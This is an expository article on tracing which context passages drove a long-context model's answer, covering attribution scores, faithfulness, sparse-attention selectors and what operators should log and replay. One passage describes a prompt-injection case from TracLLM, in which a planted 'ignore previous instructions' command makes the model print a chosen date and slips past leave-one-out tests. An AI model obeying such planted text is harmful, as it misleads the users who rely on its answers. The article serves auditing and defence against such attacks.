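# Finding which passages drove a long-context model's answer when the system selects or compresses its context

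## What it means for a passage to drive an answer

A large language model answers a question by continuing a text. That text usually holds much more than the question, such as contracts, search results, email threads, source code or the record of an earlier conversation. The whole text is the model's context, and some models accept contexts of a million tokens or more. Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the context led to a particular output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and defined an attribution method as a function that scores each part of the context for its importance to the response. A passage is one such part, treated by an auditor as a single unit. It may be a sentence, a paragraph or a fixed block of tokens.

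People want these audits for different reasons. Some rely on the answer and need to check it against its origin. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a legal document drafted by a model, where the user needs to know whether the draft follows local law and where its concepts came from. Engineers need to find the cause of a bad output. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, and *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the suggestion to a joke comment on Reddit that had ended up in the model's context. Security investigators have a harder job because somebody wrote the offending text on purpose. It may be an instruction hidden in a web page, or a false document slipped into the collection the system searches.

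### How a model reads its context

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

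log p(R | C, Q) = log p(r₁ | C, Q) + log p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) + …

Here C is the context, Q the question and R the response, with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, its probability is their product, 0.90, and its natural log-probability is −0.10. A fall of 0.69 in log-probability means that the probability has halved. Many audits track log-probability because it can change even when the answer's wording doesn't.

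Information passes from one token to another through attention, an operation that the model repeats in every layer. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which yields one score per token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

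weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

where q is the query, kⱼ the key of token j, d the length of a key, and the sum runs over all the tokens that the layer can read. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Since the weights must add up to one, tokens compete for them, and if some tokens drop out, the weights on the rest go up.

The keys and values of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the answer grows. Serving software therefore stores them in a KV cache and reuses them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the context and takes up a lot of memory for long documents.

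Retrieval-augmented generation searches an external collection for documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. A user can inspect what the search returned, but *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) points out that this gives no direct insight into which part of it influenced the response. The search step is a selector, meaning any component that decides which parts of the available text the model or one of its layers will read. Sparse attention adds further selection inside the model by letting each token read only a chosen subset of the earlier tokens, instead of all of them as in dense attention. Methods that compress the text or the cache also add selection there.

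### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are fictitious. A lawyer gives a model a case file of 131,072 tokens and asks when a supply contract ended. Passage A is the termination letter, which gives the date as 31 March 2025. Passage B is an internal memo that repeats this date. Passage C is an email with a wrong date, 30 June 2025. Passage D is an unrelated invoice. The model correctly answers "31 March 2025".

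### Availability, support and influence

Three similar questions about the termination letter have to be answered separately: whether it was available to the model, whether it supports the model's answer, and whether it influenced that answer.

Whether a passage was available to the model depends on what happened in the run. If the search step skipped the letter, the model could not read it, however prominent the letter is in the file. Software can log which passages were available as the run happens. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of records kept by AI agents, classifies evidence by whether it can be logged this way. The system can record directly that a step used a document, but somebody has to infer that the result depended on it, for example by replaying the run with the document removed.

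A passage supports a statement if the statement follows from it, whether or not the model used the passage. Worledge and colleagues describe an intuitive test from earlier work, in which a source P supports a statement s if a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s". By this test, passages A and B both support the lawyer's answer, while C contradicts it and D has no bearing on it.

A passage influences a particular system's output if changing or removing the passage would change that output or its probability. Worledge and colleagues call the search for support corroborative attribution and the search for influence contributive attribution, and the two can give opposite results. Suppose the model had wrongly added a 30-day notice period to the date in the letter and answered "30 April 2025". A search for support would find nothing because no passage supports that answer, even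 though the letter led the model to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a misread fact of this kind to argue for measuring influence, since a person needs to see the misread passage to correct the error.

Unhelpful passages can also have a large effect on a model's answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a measurement in which the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with context that lacked the information needed.

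The reverse case, support without influence, is harder to notice. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model can answer "Berlin" from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. Its output would be the same if it had taken the answer from the document. The paper therefore counts a citation as faithful only if the document was in the context, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Reading cannot confirm the causal effect. The presence of a citation cannot confirm it either, because the larger models tested in *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) cited claims from memory about as readily as claims from the context. A model is unlikely to know the end date of a private supply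 contract from training, but it could well know about a famous merger that way.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Influence splits into two properties that an auditor can measure. A passage is necessary for an answer if the answer fails without it. A passage is sufficient if it alone is enough to produce the answer. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, express both as changes in log-probability. For a set of passages E,

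necessity of E = log p(R | C without E) subtracted from log p(R | C)

sufficiency of E = log p(R | C) subtracted from log p(R | E alone)

The question stays in the input throughout. A high necessity score means the response became much less probable when E was removed. A sufficiency score near or above zero means E alone keeps the response about as probable as the full context did. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses the same principle in an older pair of measures for text classifiers, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

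For the contract case, the invented numbers come out as follows.

| What the model reads | Probability of "31 March 2025" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 0.90 | |
| File without A | 0.88 | necessity of A: 0.02 |
| File without B | 0.89 | necessity of B: 0.01 |
| File without A and B | 0.05 | necessity of A and B together: 2.89 |
| File without C | 0.96 | necessity of C: −0.06 |
| File without D | 0.90 | necessity of D: 0.00 |
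| A alone | 0.93 | sufficiency of A: 0.03 |
| B alone | 0.85 | sufficiency of B: −0.06 |
| D alone | 0.02 | sufficiency of D: −3.81 |

The letter and the memo both give the date, so the model can still find it when only one of them is removed. Removing the letter alone therefore changes the answer little, and removing the memo alone changes it even less, though both matter. Only removing both shows how much the answer depends on them. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that redundancy is common in neural networks, so an intervention that changes nothing does not show that what it removed played no causal role.

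In *TracLLM*, Wang and colleagues describe a context with two passages that both lead to the same release date for a television series. One is a genuine announcement, and the other is a planted command to ignore previous instructions and print that date. Removing the planted text barely lowers the probability of the answer, so a test that removes passages one at a time misses the attack. A sufficiency test would catch it, because the command produces the answer on its own. But a sufficiency test misses passages that produce the answer only in combination. For example, a model needs both "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

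The email in the table has a negative necessity score because the correct answer becomes more probable without it. The email influenced the output by making the wrong date more probable. A passage with a low or negative score for the answer the model gave can therefore still matter a lot, for instance to an engineer who wants to know why the model is less certain than it should be.

Authors use "sufficient" in several senses. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, passages are sufficient if they contain the information needed to derive a complete answer, whatever a model then does with them. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) sets out a causal sense that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is the probability that introducing the cause would produce the outcome in a situation where both are absent. For the lawyer's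 file, that would mean taking a version without the letter, for which the model doesn't give the right answer, and adding the letter. Stripping the full file down to the letter is a different test because it also removes the competing email and some 130,000 tokens of other material. A passage can pass that test and still fail to produce the answer when other material is present.

Selectors create a further difficulty, which an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain. A fictional bank checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. Had her credit been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. Neither change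 alters the result, so by a simple "but for" test neither factor caused the rejection, although her gender was plainly the reason. The theory of actual causality solves this by changing one factor while holding fixed other things that really happened. Alice did not fail a credit check, and if we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan.

Now suppose the lawyer's system has a search step that passes the model only one document containing a contract date, and it picked the letter. If an auditor deletes the letter from the file and reruns everything, the search step picks the memo instead and the answer stays the same. Deleting only the memo doesn't change the answer either, because the model never received it. To see that the letter drove the answer in this run, the auditor has to delete it and hold the selector's other choices fixed, so that the model still doesn't receive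 the memo. The full rerun shows whether the system would have found the date without the letter.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what influenced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached the prediction.

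In the contract case, most lawyers would believe the explanation "the model took the date from the termination letter", because that is where such a date should come from. But if the selector had passed the model only the memo, the explanation would be false even though the answer was right. The false explanation would matter in another file where the memo's author had mistyped the date, because a lawyer who believed that the system reads termination letters would have no reason to check the memo.

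According to Jacovi and Goldberg, human ratings can't show whether an explanation reflects how a model decided. Raters can judge only whether the explanation looks reasonable, and if they already understood the model, they would not need an explanation. Better decisions by users who see the explanations are not enough evidence either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

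They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. An auditor can test the claim about the termination letter in this way. If the claim is right, removing the letter and leaving the memo unread should sharply reduce the probability of "31 March 2025".

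## Recording every stage that selects or compresses the context

Before testing whether the termination letter drove the lawyer's answer, an auditor needs to know what happened to the letter on its way to the model. Several selectors may have handled it, and any of them could have dropped it. A selection record lists what each selector kept and dropped during one run.

Text dropped at one stage can sometimes be recovered later. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) sorts compression methods by what it takes to return information to the computation. If a search step passes over a document, a later search can still find it, though the model then has to process the text from scratch. If the serving software moves part of the KV cache to slower memory, it can copy that part back. If it deletes cache entries, they are gone for the rest of the run. Sparse attention keeps the whole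 cache but reads only part of it at each step, and the next step can read a different part.

### Search, reranking and text compression

Many systems follow the search with a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that rescores the results, and pass on only the top few. In the lawyer's system, the search might return 50 documents and the reranker keep five. If the letter came sixth, the model never received it. If the log lists only the top five, an auditor can't tell whether the reranker dropped the letter or the search missed it. The record should therefore include the search query, both rankings with their scores, and the two cutoffs. It should also include a hash of each document's text, so that an auditor can detect whether the document was edited after the run.

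Models now make some of these choices themselves. The report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists special tokens that prompt the model to decide whether a request needs a web search, write the search queries, and choose which web addresses in the request to open. Chat software also removes text. In conversations with V4, it discards the model's earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, unless the conversation involves tools. The most useful item in the record is the exact sequence of tokens the model received, because it shows the combined effect of all these steps.

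Text compression shortens the material before the model reads it by deleting words, writing a summary or replacing the text with a few vectors. The original stays on disk, but the model can't consult it unless the system fetches it. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) distinguishes methods that reduce the number of tokens reaching the model from methods that make attention over those tokens cheaper, and notes that one system can use both. For text compression, the auditor needs the text before and after compression, and the compressor's version and settings. If the model received only "contract terminated, spring 2025", the auditor can see from the original that the compressor dropped an exact date.

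### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

Inside the model, sparse attention makes a new selection for each token it processes. The best-documented design is DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It adds a small scoring component, the lightning indexer, to each attention layer. When the layer processes token t, the indexer gives each earlier token s a score:

I(t,s) = Σⱼ wₜ,ⱼ · ReLU(qₜ,ⱼ · kₛ)

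The indexer has several heads, meaning parallel copies of the same operation. Each head j has its own query qₜ,ⱼ and weight wₜ,ⱼ, both computed from token t. All heads share one key kₛ, computed from token s. These queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention. ReLU changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

Suppose an indexer has two heads with weights 0.7 and 0.3. For a token in the termination letter, the heads' dot products are 2.0 and −3.0. ReLU sets the negative one to 0, so the token's score is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. For a token in the invoice, the dot products are 0.5 and 0.8, so the score is 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59, and the letter's token ranks higher. Without ReLU, the second head would have lowered the letter token's score to 0.5, and the invoice's token would have ranked higher.

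The layer then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all its main attention heads read only those tokens. In the lawyer's file of 131,072 tokens, that is 1.6% of the text. Each layer makes a new selection for each token it processes, so the letter can be left out of one selection and included in another.

The software can't train the indexer directly on the model's errors. A token is either in the top 2,048 or not, and such a hard cutoff gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to predict where dense attention would look, starting from an existing model with dense attention. In a warm-up stage it froze everything except the indexer. For each token t, it added up the attention weights of all the main heads and rescaled the sums to total one, which gave a target distribution pₜ. A softmax turned the index scores into a second distribution,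 and training reduced the difference between the two:

L = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ softmax(Iₜ)), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ pₛ log(pₛ / qₛ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distributions match and grows as they differ more. If dense attention puts 0.7 of its weight on the letter, 0.2 on the memo and 0.1 on the invoice, and the indexer predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085.

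The warm-up took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. During this longer stage, the indexer still learned only from the divergence, and the rest of the model learned only from predicting text. An index score therefore predicts how much attention a token will receive, summed over all heads. The indexer's training did not measure whether a token helped the model give the right answer. The divergence in the longer stage also covered only the selected tokens, so a token that the indexer wrongly left out did not enter the loss.

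### Selecting blocks and sharing selections between layers

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the selector used in MiniMax's M3 model. It picks whole blocks of 128 tokens, and each block gets the score of its highest-scoring token. For each token it processes, a layer reads 16 blocks, always including the one that contains that token. That is 2,048 tokens, again 1.6% of the lawyer's file.

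The record means something different here, though, because each block is ranked by its highest-scoring token, and the model then reads all 128 tokens of any block selected. If a block holds the end of the invoice and the start of the letter, its selection doesn't show which document contained the high-scoring token. The auditor needs the individual token scores to find out. MiniMax's layers also select blocks separately for each group of attention heads, so the record needs an entry for each group. The training resembles DeepSeek's, with a warm-up on full attention and a divergence loss, but the target is the average attention of the heads in one group.

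An indexer still has to score every earlier token, which becomes slow in long texts. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed a layer with DeepSeek's design while it generated text. The indexer took 61% of the layer's time with 128,000 tokens of context and 90% with a million. Their own design, built for the LongCat models of the company Meituan, makes one selection for every two layers. Each selection always includes the first 16 tokens of the context and the latest 1,024, plus about 1,024 tokens chosen from the text in between. For long inputs, a rougher step first scores pages of 128 tokens, and the indexer then searches only the 1,024 pages with the highest scores.

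The rough step needs no extra training. The software switches it on only above about 256,000 tokens, so the same letter can go through different selectors in a short file and a long one. If the letter's page fails the rough step, the indexer never scores the letter. A record of only the final selection would not show which stage dropped it.

*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shares selections more widely. Some layers keep their indexer, and each of the others reuses the selection from the nearest lower layer that has one. In a test model with 30 billion parameters, Bai and colleagues removed three quarters of the indexers with little loss of quality. Zan and colleagues, however, measured a loss of accuracy on long texts when four layers shared one selection, and suggest that differences in architecture and context length may explain the disagreement. Bai and colleagues also found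 that adjacent layers share 70% to 100% of their selected tokens, while Zan and colleagues found 57.4%, but the latter took the top tokens from a model with full attention and no indexer.

One version of IndexCache works on a trained model without changing its weights. If an operator installs it on a server, the model will attend to different tokens under the same name and version number. The record therefore has to include which layers computed a selection and which reused one.

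### KV eviction

KV eviction deletes entries from the cache when memory runs short. Methods differ in what they keep; StreamingLLM, for example, keeps the entries for a few tokens from the start of the text and a window of recent ones. Gou classes the loss as irrecoverable. If the software deletes the letter's entries after the tenth word of the answer, the model can't use them to generate the eleventh. Some information from the letter may survive in the entries of later tokens that attended to it before the deletion.

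The record has to include the time of each deletion as well as the layer and position, because the letter was available while the model generated some words of the answer but not others. Many eviction methods also delete different tokens in different heads, so a single list for the whole model may not be enough.

Serving software also clears old material from its prefix cache, which lets it reuse work when several requests begin with the same text. This normally removes nothing from the context, because the software can process the text again. A log should record these events separately from KV eviction.

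### Merging tokens into compressed entries

DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, combines selection with compression. Most of its layers merge the entries for several tokens into one and discard the originals, so the merge cannot be undone during the run. Raschka, who writes explanations of language models, notes that merging loses some of the fine detail in the earlier context.

The two kinds of compressed layer alternate through most of the model. A 4:1 layer has a quarter as many entries as tokens, and an indexer picks the highest-scoring entries for each token, using the same score as in V3.2. It picks 1,024 entries in the larger model, V4-Pro, and 512 in the smaller V4-Flash. In a 128:1 layer, each entry stands for 128 tokens, and the layer reads all the entries without an indexer. Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because a token can't read a compressed entry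 until that entry's block is complete.

For a context of one million tokens, a 4:1 layer stores 250,000 entries and a 128:1 layer stores about 7,800. V4-Pro selects 0.4% of the entries in each 4:1 layer. For the lawyer's file, a 4:1 layer stores 32,768 entries and a 128:1 layer stores 1,024, and V4-Pro selects 3.1% of the entries in each 4:1 layer.

Short descriptions of the 4:1 layers can mislead an auditor. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, explains that the compressor turns every four tokens into one entry. That is the right ratio, but DeepSeek's formula builds each entry from eight tokens:

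entry i = Σ (over block i) Sᵃⱼ ⊙ Cᵃⱼ + Σ (over block i−1) Sᵇⱼ ⊙ Cᵇⱼ

A block here is four tokens. The model computes two vectors for each token j, Cᵃⱼ for its own block's entry and Cᵇⱼ for the next block's entry, so each token contributes to two neighbouring entries and the windows overlap. S is the set of mixing weights, which come from a softmax over all eight tokens in a window, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The developers of the serving program vLLM describe the same layout as a weighted sum of eight tokens that moves forward four at a time. The 128:1 layers have no overlap.

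Each entry has 512 numbers, and each number has its own mixing weights. A token might supply most of one number and almost none of the next, so no single percentage gives its share of an entry.

Suppose the termination letter occupies tokens 40,000 to 40,599, counting from zero. In a 4:1 layer, entries 10,000 to 10,150 contain some of it. Entry 10,000 covers tokens 39,996 to 40,003, so half of its tokens come from the document before the letter. An auditor who assumed four tokens per entry would leave out entry 10,150, which contains the letter's last four tokens. In a 128:1 layer, the letter is spread over entries 312 to 317, and only the middle four contain nothing else. Entry 317 covers the letter's last 24 tokens and the 104 tokens after it.

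The overlap also affects how much text a selection covers. If V4-Pro picks 1,024 entries, they draw on 4,100 tokens when they are all in a row and 8,192 when no two are adjacent. A list of entry numbers is therefore of little use without the rule that maps them to tokens.

DeepSeek has already changed that rule. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model without overlap or 128:1 layers. In the lower half of the model, most layers merge two tokens into one entry. In the upper half, each token has its own entry. Each layer reads 512 entries, and most layers reuse an earlier layer's stored entries and selection.

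The first layer of the upper half scores all the entries, makes its own selection, and also picks a candidate pool of up to 2,048 groups of eight positions. Four later layers make new selections, but only from this pool of up to 16,384 positions. If the letter isn't in the pool for a given token, those layers can't select it, however well it would have scored. The record therefore has to include the pool as well as the selections.

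### Quantization

Quantization keeps every token but rounds its cached numbers to fewer bits, which discards the original values. V4 stores most of the cache in eight-bit numbers, and V4.1-Flash uses four bits for its main cache.

Quantization removes no passages, but it can change which entries a selector picks. When DeepSeek reduced V4's index scores from 32 bits to 16, the selector still picked 99.7% of the same entries. For V4-Pro, the remaining 0.3% is about three of the 1,024 entries for each token and layer. The number formats of the cache, the indexer and the scores should therefore be recorded. Some of them are start-up options in vLLM's instructions for running V4, so two operators can run the same model with different formats.

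### What to log and who can obtain it

How much someone can record depends on their access to the system. A customer who sends requests to a hosted model through its programming interface (API) sees those requests and the responses. The server operator can save much more. If the model has open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it, an auditor can save whatever it computes, but only in a new run.

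| What to log | API access | Serving logs | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries, rankings and cutoffs | If the customer runs the search or the provider returns them | Yes, if the search service saves them | Only from the original log |
| Text before and after compression | If the customer runs the compressor | Yes, if saved | Only from the original log |
| Exact tokens that the model received | Usually only the text the customer sent | Yes | Only from the original log |
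| Response and its log-probabilities | Response always, log-probabilities from some providers | Yes, if saved | Yes, by recomputing them |
| Selections and candidate pools in each layer | No | Only if the operator adds code to save them | Yes, for a new run |
| KV entries deleted, with times | No | Only if the operator adds code to save them | Yes, for a new run with the same eviction method |
| Model version, software, number formats and hardware | Usually only a model name | Yes | The auditor sets them and may not match the original |
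| Length of the text reused from the prefix cache | Some providers report it | Yes | The auditor sets it |

Operators have to save the selections while the model runs. In the IndexCache design, for example, the software holds only the current selection, which the next layer with an indexer overwrites. The stored cache lasts longer, but not indefinitely. DeepSeek keeps the main cache of V4.1-Flash for at least 72 hours and the cache for the most recent tokens for only minutes.

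The amount of data depends on the design. The table below counts the positions selected for each generated token, excluding the recent tokens and 128:1 entries that the model always reads. The figure for V3.2 assumes 61 layers, as in vLLM's estimate.

| Model | Selections per token | Positions in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 2,048 | 124,928 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 1,024 | 30,720 |
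| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 | 512 | 10,752 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 512 | 4,096 |

At four bytes per position, V3.2's selections take up about half a megabyte per token. A 200-token answer would need 100 megabytes, which is easy to store. But the model also makes selections while it reads the file, and these matter because the date can reach the answer through later tokens that read the letter. Saving the selections for all 131,072 tokens would take about 65 gigabytes. An operator might save the selections for the answer in every run and recover the rest by replaying the run.

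With open weights, an auditor can change the selection as well as observe it. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) ran V4-Flash on two graphics processors and restricted which parts of the context the model's selectors could consider. The paper counted the positions that the indexer scanned, not the entries that attention then read. A log should record these two counts separately, because a passage outside the scanned range could not have been selected.

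### Replaying a run

If nobody saved the selections, an auditor can try to recover them by running the model again on the same tokens. This works only if the second run makes the same selections, which isn't guaranteed because computers round after every addition and the result can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

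Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the split can depend on how many other requests they are handling. This can change the rounding, so the same input can get slightly different scores in different runs. With dense attention, a tiny difference in a score usually changes the output only slightly, but top-k selection, which keeps only the k highest scores, can drop a token because of it. If k is 2,048 and the letter's date ranks 2,048th in one run and 2,049th in the next, the layer uses the date only in the first run. Later layers then receive different inputs and may also make different selections.

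Ties cause a similar problem. The 16-bit format that V4 uses for index scores has only 128 values between 1 and 2. If all 32,768 entries of the lawyer's file had scores in that range, an average of 256 entries would share each value. When several entries tie at the cutoff, the software needs a fixed rule for choosing among them, such as taking the earliest. Without one, the choice may depend on which processor finishes first.

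Lai and colleagues found that three top-k selection programs picked identical sets from the same 32-bit scores. But a replay also has to produce the same scores. DeepSeek wrote its V4 software so that a token's output is identical to the last bit wherever it sits in a batch of requests. To do this, DeepSeek replaced a common way of splitting attention among processors with one that always adds in the same order. Other operators may run the same weights with different software. LMSYS (2026), for example, lists its own top-k program among the components its serving software, SGLang, uses to run V4. An auditor should therefore run the same request several times, alone and alongside others, and compare the selections before relying on a replay.

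The prefix cache can alter the result even if the arithmetic is exact. When V4.1-Flash reuses stored text but has lost the cache for the most recent tokens, it rebuilds that cache from the last 128 tokens alone. A token normally reads the latest 128 tokens, counting itself. If the rebuilding starts at token 10,000, token 10,005 can read only six tokens. An exact reconstruction would have to go back 128 tokens for every layer. DeepSeek found that the shortcut hardly affects response quality, but it makes the stored numbers depend on where the reused text ended. A replay that starts from an empty cache can't reproduce them, so the auditor needs that position from the original log.

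During the replay, the auditor can supply the recorded response and have the model compute the probability of each token. The model should not write a new answer, because one different word would change everything after it. Submitting the response as part of the prompt is fastest, but vLLM stores numbers more precisely while V4 reads a prompt than while it generates text. A close replay therefore feeds in the recorded tokens one at a time through the software's generation path. Search results and other tool outputs should also come from the log. DeepSeek's training system already does this for agents by saving every command with its result and returning the saved results after an interruption.

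If the operator saved the selections, the auditor can force the model to use them. DeepSeek does something similar with V3.2's experts, the subnetworks of which the model runs only a few for each token. Small numerical differences can change which experts the model picks, so DeepSeek records the choice when the model generates text and enforces it when training on that text. It found this crucial for stable training. The same approach would work for attention. A layer in IndexCache already takes its selection from a buffer instead of computing one, so an auditor could fill such a buffer from the saved selections.

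With forced selections, the auditor can delete the letter while the other choices stay fixed, as the contract case requires. In DeepSeek-V4, however, the auditor can't cut out the letter's tokens and keep the later entries. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that a compressed entry is valid only for the preceding text from which the model built it. Removing the letter's 600 tokens also moves the boundaries of the 128:1 blocks, because 600 is not a multiple of 128. Entry 400 would then stand for different tokens, and a saved selection that refers to entries by number could point to the wrong text. Replacing the letter with neutral text of exactly 600 tokens keeps the numbering intact, but the model still has to recompute the later entries.

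## What the selection record shows and what it leaves out

Whether the selection record for the lawyer's run explains the answer depends mostly on where in the system the selection took place. The explanation would be that the model read the listed passages, so the answer came from them.

### Text that never entered the input

If the search step dropped a document and no other part of the system passed its text on, the document cannot have influenced the answer through the model's input. This is the firmest conclusion a selection record allows, and it holds for any model because the input tokens did not include the document. If the invoice is missing from the exact tokens the model received, the auditor can rule it out without running any test.

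The conclusion covers only that one route. Suppose the reranker dropped the termination letter and the model still answered "31 March 2025". The date could have come from the memo, from a search summary that quoted the letter, or from an earlier turn in which the model had read the letter and stated the date. So before ruling out the letter's content, the auditor should search the input for the date as well as the letter.

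Some text classifiers are designed around this argument. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with three components. The first is a model that reads the whole text and learns to predict its label. Each token gets an importance score from this model's attention weights or from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token. The second component, an extractor, uses these scores to pick a snippet, such as the highest-scoring tokens or the best continuous span. The third is a separate classifier that learns and predicts from the snippets alone. In the main experiments, the snippets contained between 10% and 30% of each text.

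The snippet faithfully explains the final classifier's decision in the sense that no other text could have contributed to it. The importance scores need not be faithful to the first model, because they are only used to choose the text. Jain and colleagues also found that variants of this design predicted labels better than earlier systems that trained selection and prediction together. A search step followed by a language model has a similar structure on a larger scale.

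The guarantee does not cover which parts of the snippet the model used. A classifier that receives 70 words might use only three of them, and a model that receives five documents might use only one.

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a deeper objection, that a selector can encode the answer in its choice of text. For example, an extractor for film reviews could pass on a comma when the review is positive and a full stop when it is negative. The classifier could then learn to predict every label from that one punctuation mark. The snippet would be exactly what the classifier read, but a person could not learn from it why the review counts as positive, because the extractor had already decided. In Jain and colleagues' design, the extractor gets no feedback from the final classifier, so training does not directly encourage the two to develop such a code. But the first model has learned to predict the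 label from the full text before it scores any tokens, and its prediction can affect which tokens are selected.

A milder version of this can easily occur in document systems. Suppose the lawyer's reranker receives both the letter and the email with the wrong date, and passes on only the letter. The model then copies the only date it has. The answer came from the letter, but the reranker's selection determined that it was 31 March rather than 30 June. An auditor who wants to know why the system gave one date rather than the other has to examine the reranker's scores, and the email matters to that question even though the model never received it.

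### Unselected tokens inside the model

A passage's exclusion is much weaker evidence that it did not affect the answer when the whole file has entered the model and a sparse attention layer makes the selection. The layer operates on states, the lists of numbers that the model keeps for each token and updates in every layer. A token's state can contain information from many earlier tokens. For this reason, Jain and colleagues call it misleading to display attention weights as a heat map over the original words.

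Suppose the last token of the lawyer's question attends to the letter in layer 10 and picks up the date, and the first token of the answer attends to that question token in layer 30. If no answer token selects the letter in any layer, the selection record for the answer tokens won't include the letter, even though the date came from it.

To rule out the letter, an auditor would have to trace the selections backwards. The trace starts with the token whose state produces the next word of the answer. It adds the tokens that this one selected in the top layer, then the tokens that all of these selected in the layer below, and so on down to the input:

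R(ℓ−1) = R(ℓ) ∪ all positions selected in layer ℓ by the tokens in R(ℓ)

R(ℓ) is the set of positions whose states after layer ℓ can affect the answer. Every position in R(ℓ) is also in R(ℓ−1), because each token carries its own state from one layer to the next. If no token of the letter is in R(0), the letter could not have reached this word through attention, given the model's selections.

This set can grow quickly. If one token selects 2,048 others and each of those selects 2,048 more, two layers could in principle reach 4.2 million positions, 32 times the length of the lawyer's file. Real selections overlap, so the true number is smaller, but information can spread through dozens of layers in a large model. The trace also requires the selections for every token in the file, not just those for the answer. For DeepSeek-V3.2, these take up about 65 gigabytes.

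Even through direct attention alone, an answer token can draw on far more of the file than the 1.6% that one layer selects. If no two of V3.2's 61 layers selected the same token, their 124,928 selected positions would cover 95% of the file.

That is an upper limit, and measured overlaps between layers suggest a much lower figure. Bai and colleagues found 70% to 100% overlap between neighbouring layers in a 47-layer model. They compared all pairs of layers on 768 texts of 200,000 tokens each and found clusters of layers with similar selections, such as layers 17 to 30. Early and late layers shared at most 40% of their selected tokens. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) also reports strong overlap between adjacent layers in models with DeepSeek's design.

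If V3.2 had the same overlaps, each layer after the first would add at most 30% of 2,048 tokens, or about 614. All 61 layers together would then read at most 38,900 positions, or 30% of the file. They would read at least about 3,300 positions, or 2.5%, because early and late layers overlap little. A record from a single layer would therefore omit a large share of the positions the model read to produce even one answer token.

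In some models, tokens can also influence the answer through routes that a list of selected tokens doesn't cover. *LISA* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) modifies existing reasoning models so that most layers apply ordinary attention to only 256 selected tokens. Five of the 28 layers keep dense attention. The other 23 also have a linear-attention branch, which adds every token to a fixed-size running summary. An unselected token can therefore reach the answer through the dense layers or the summary.

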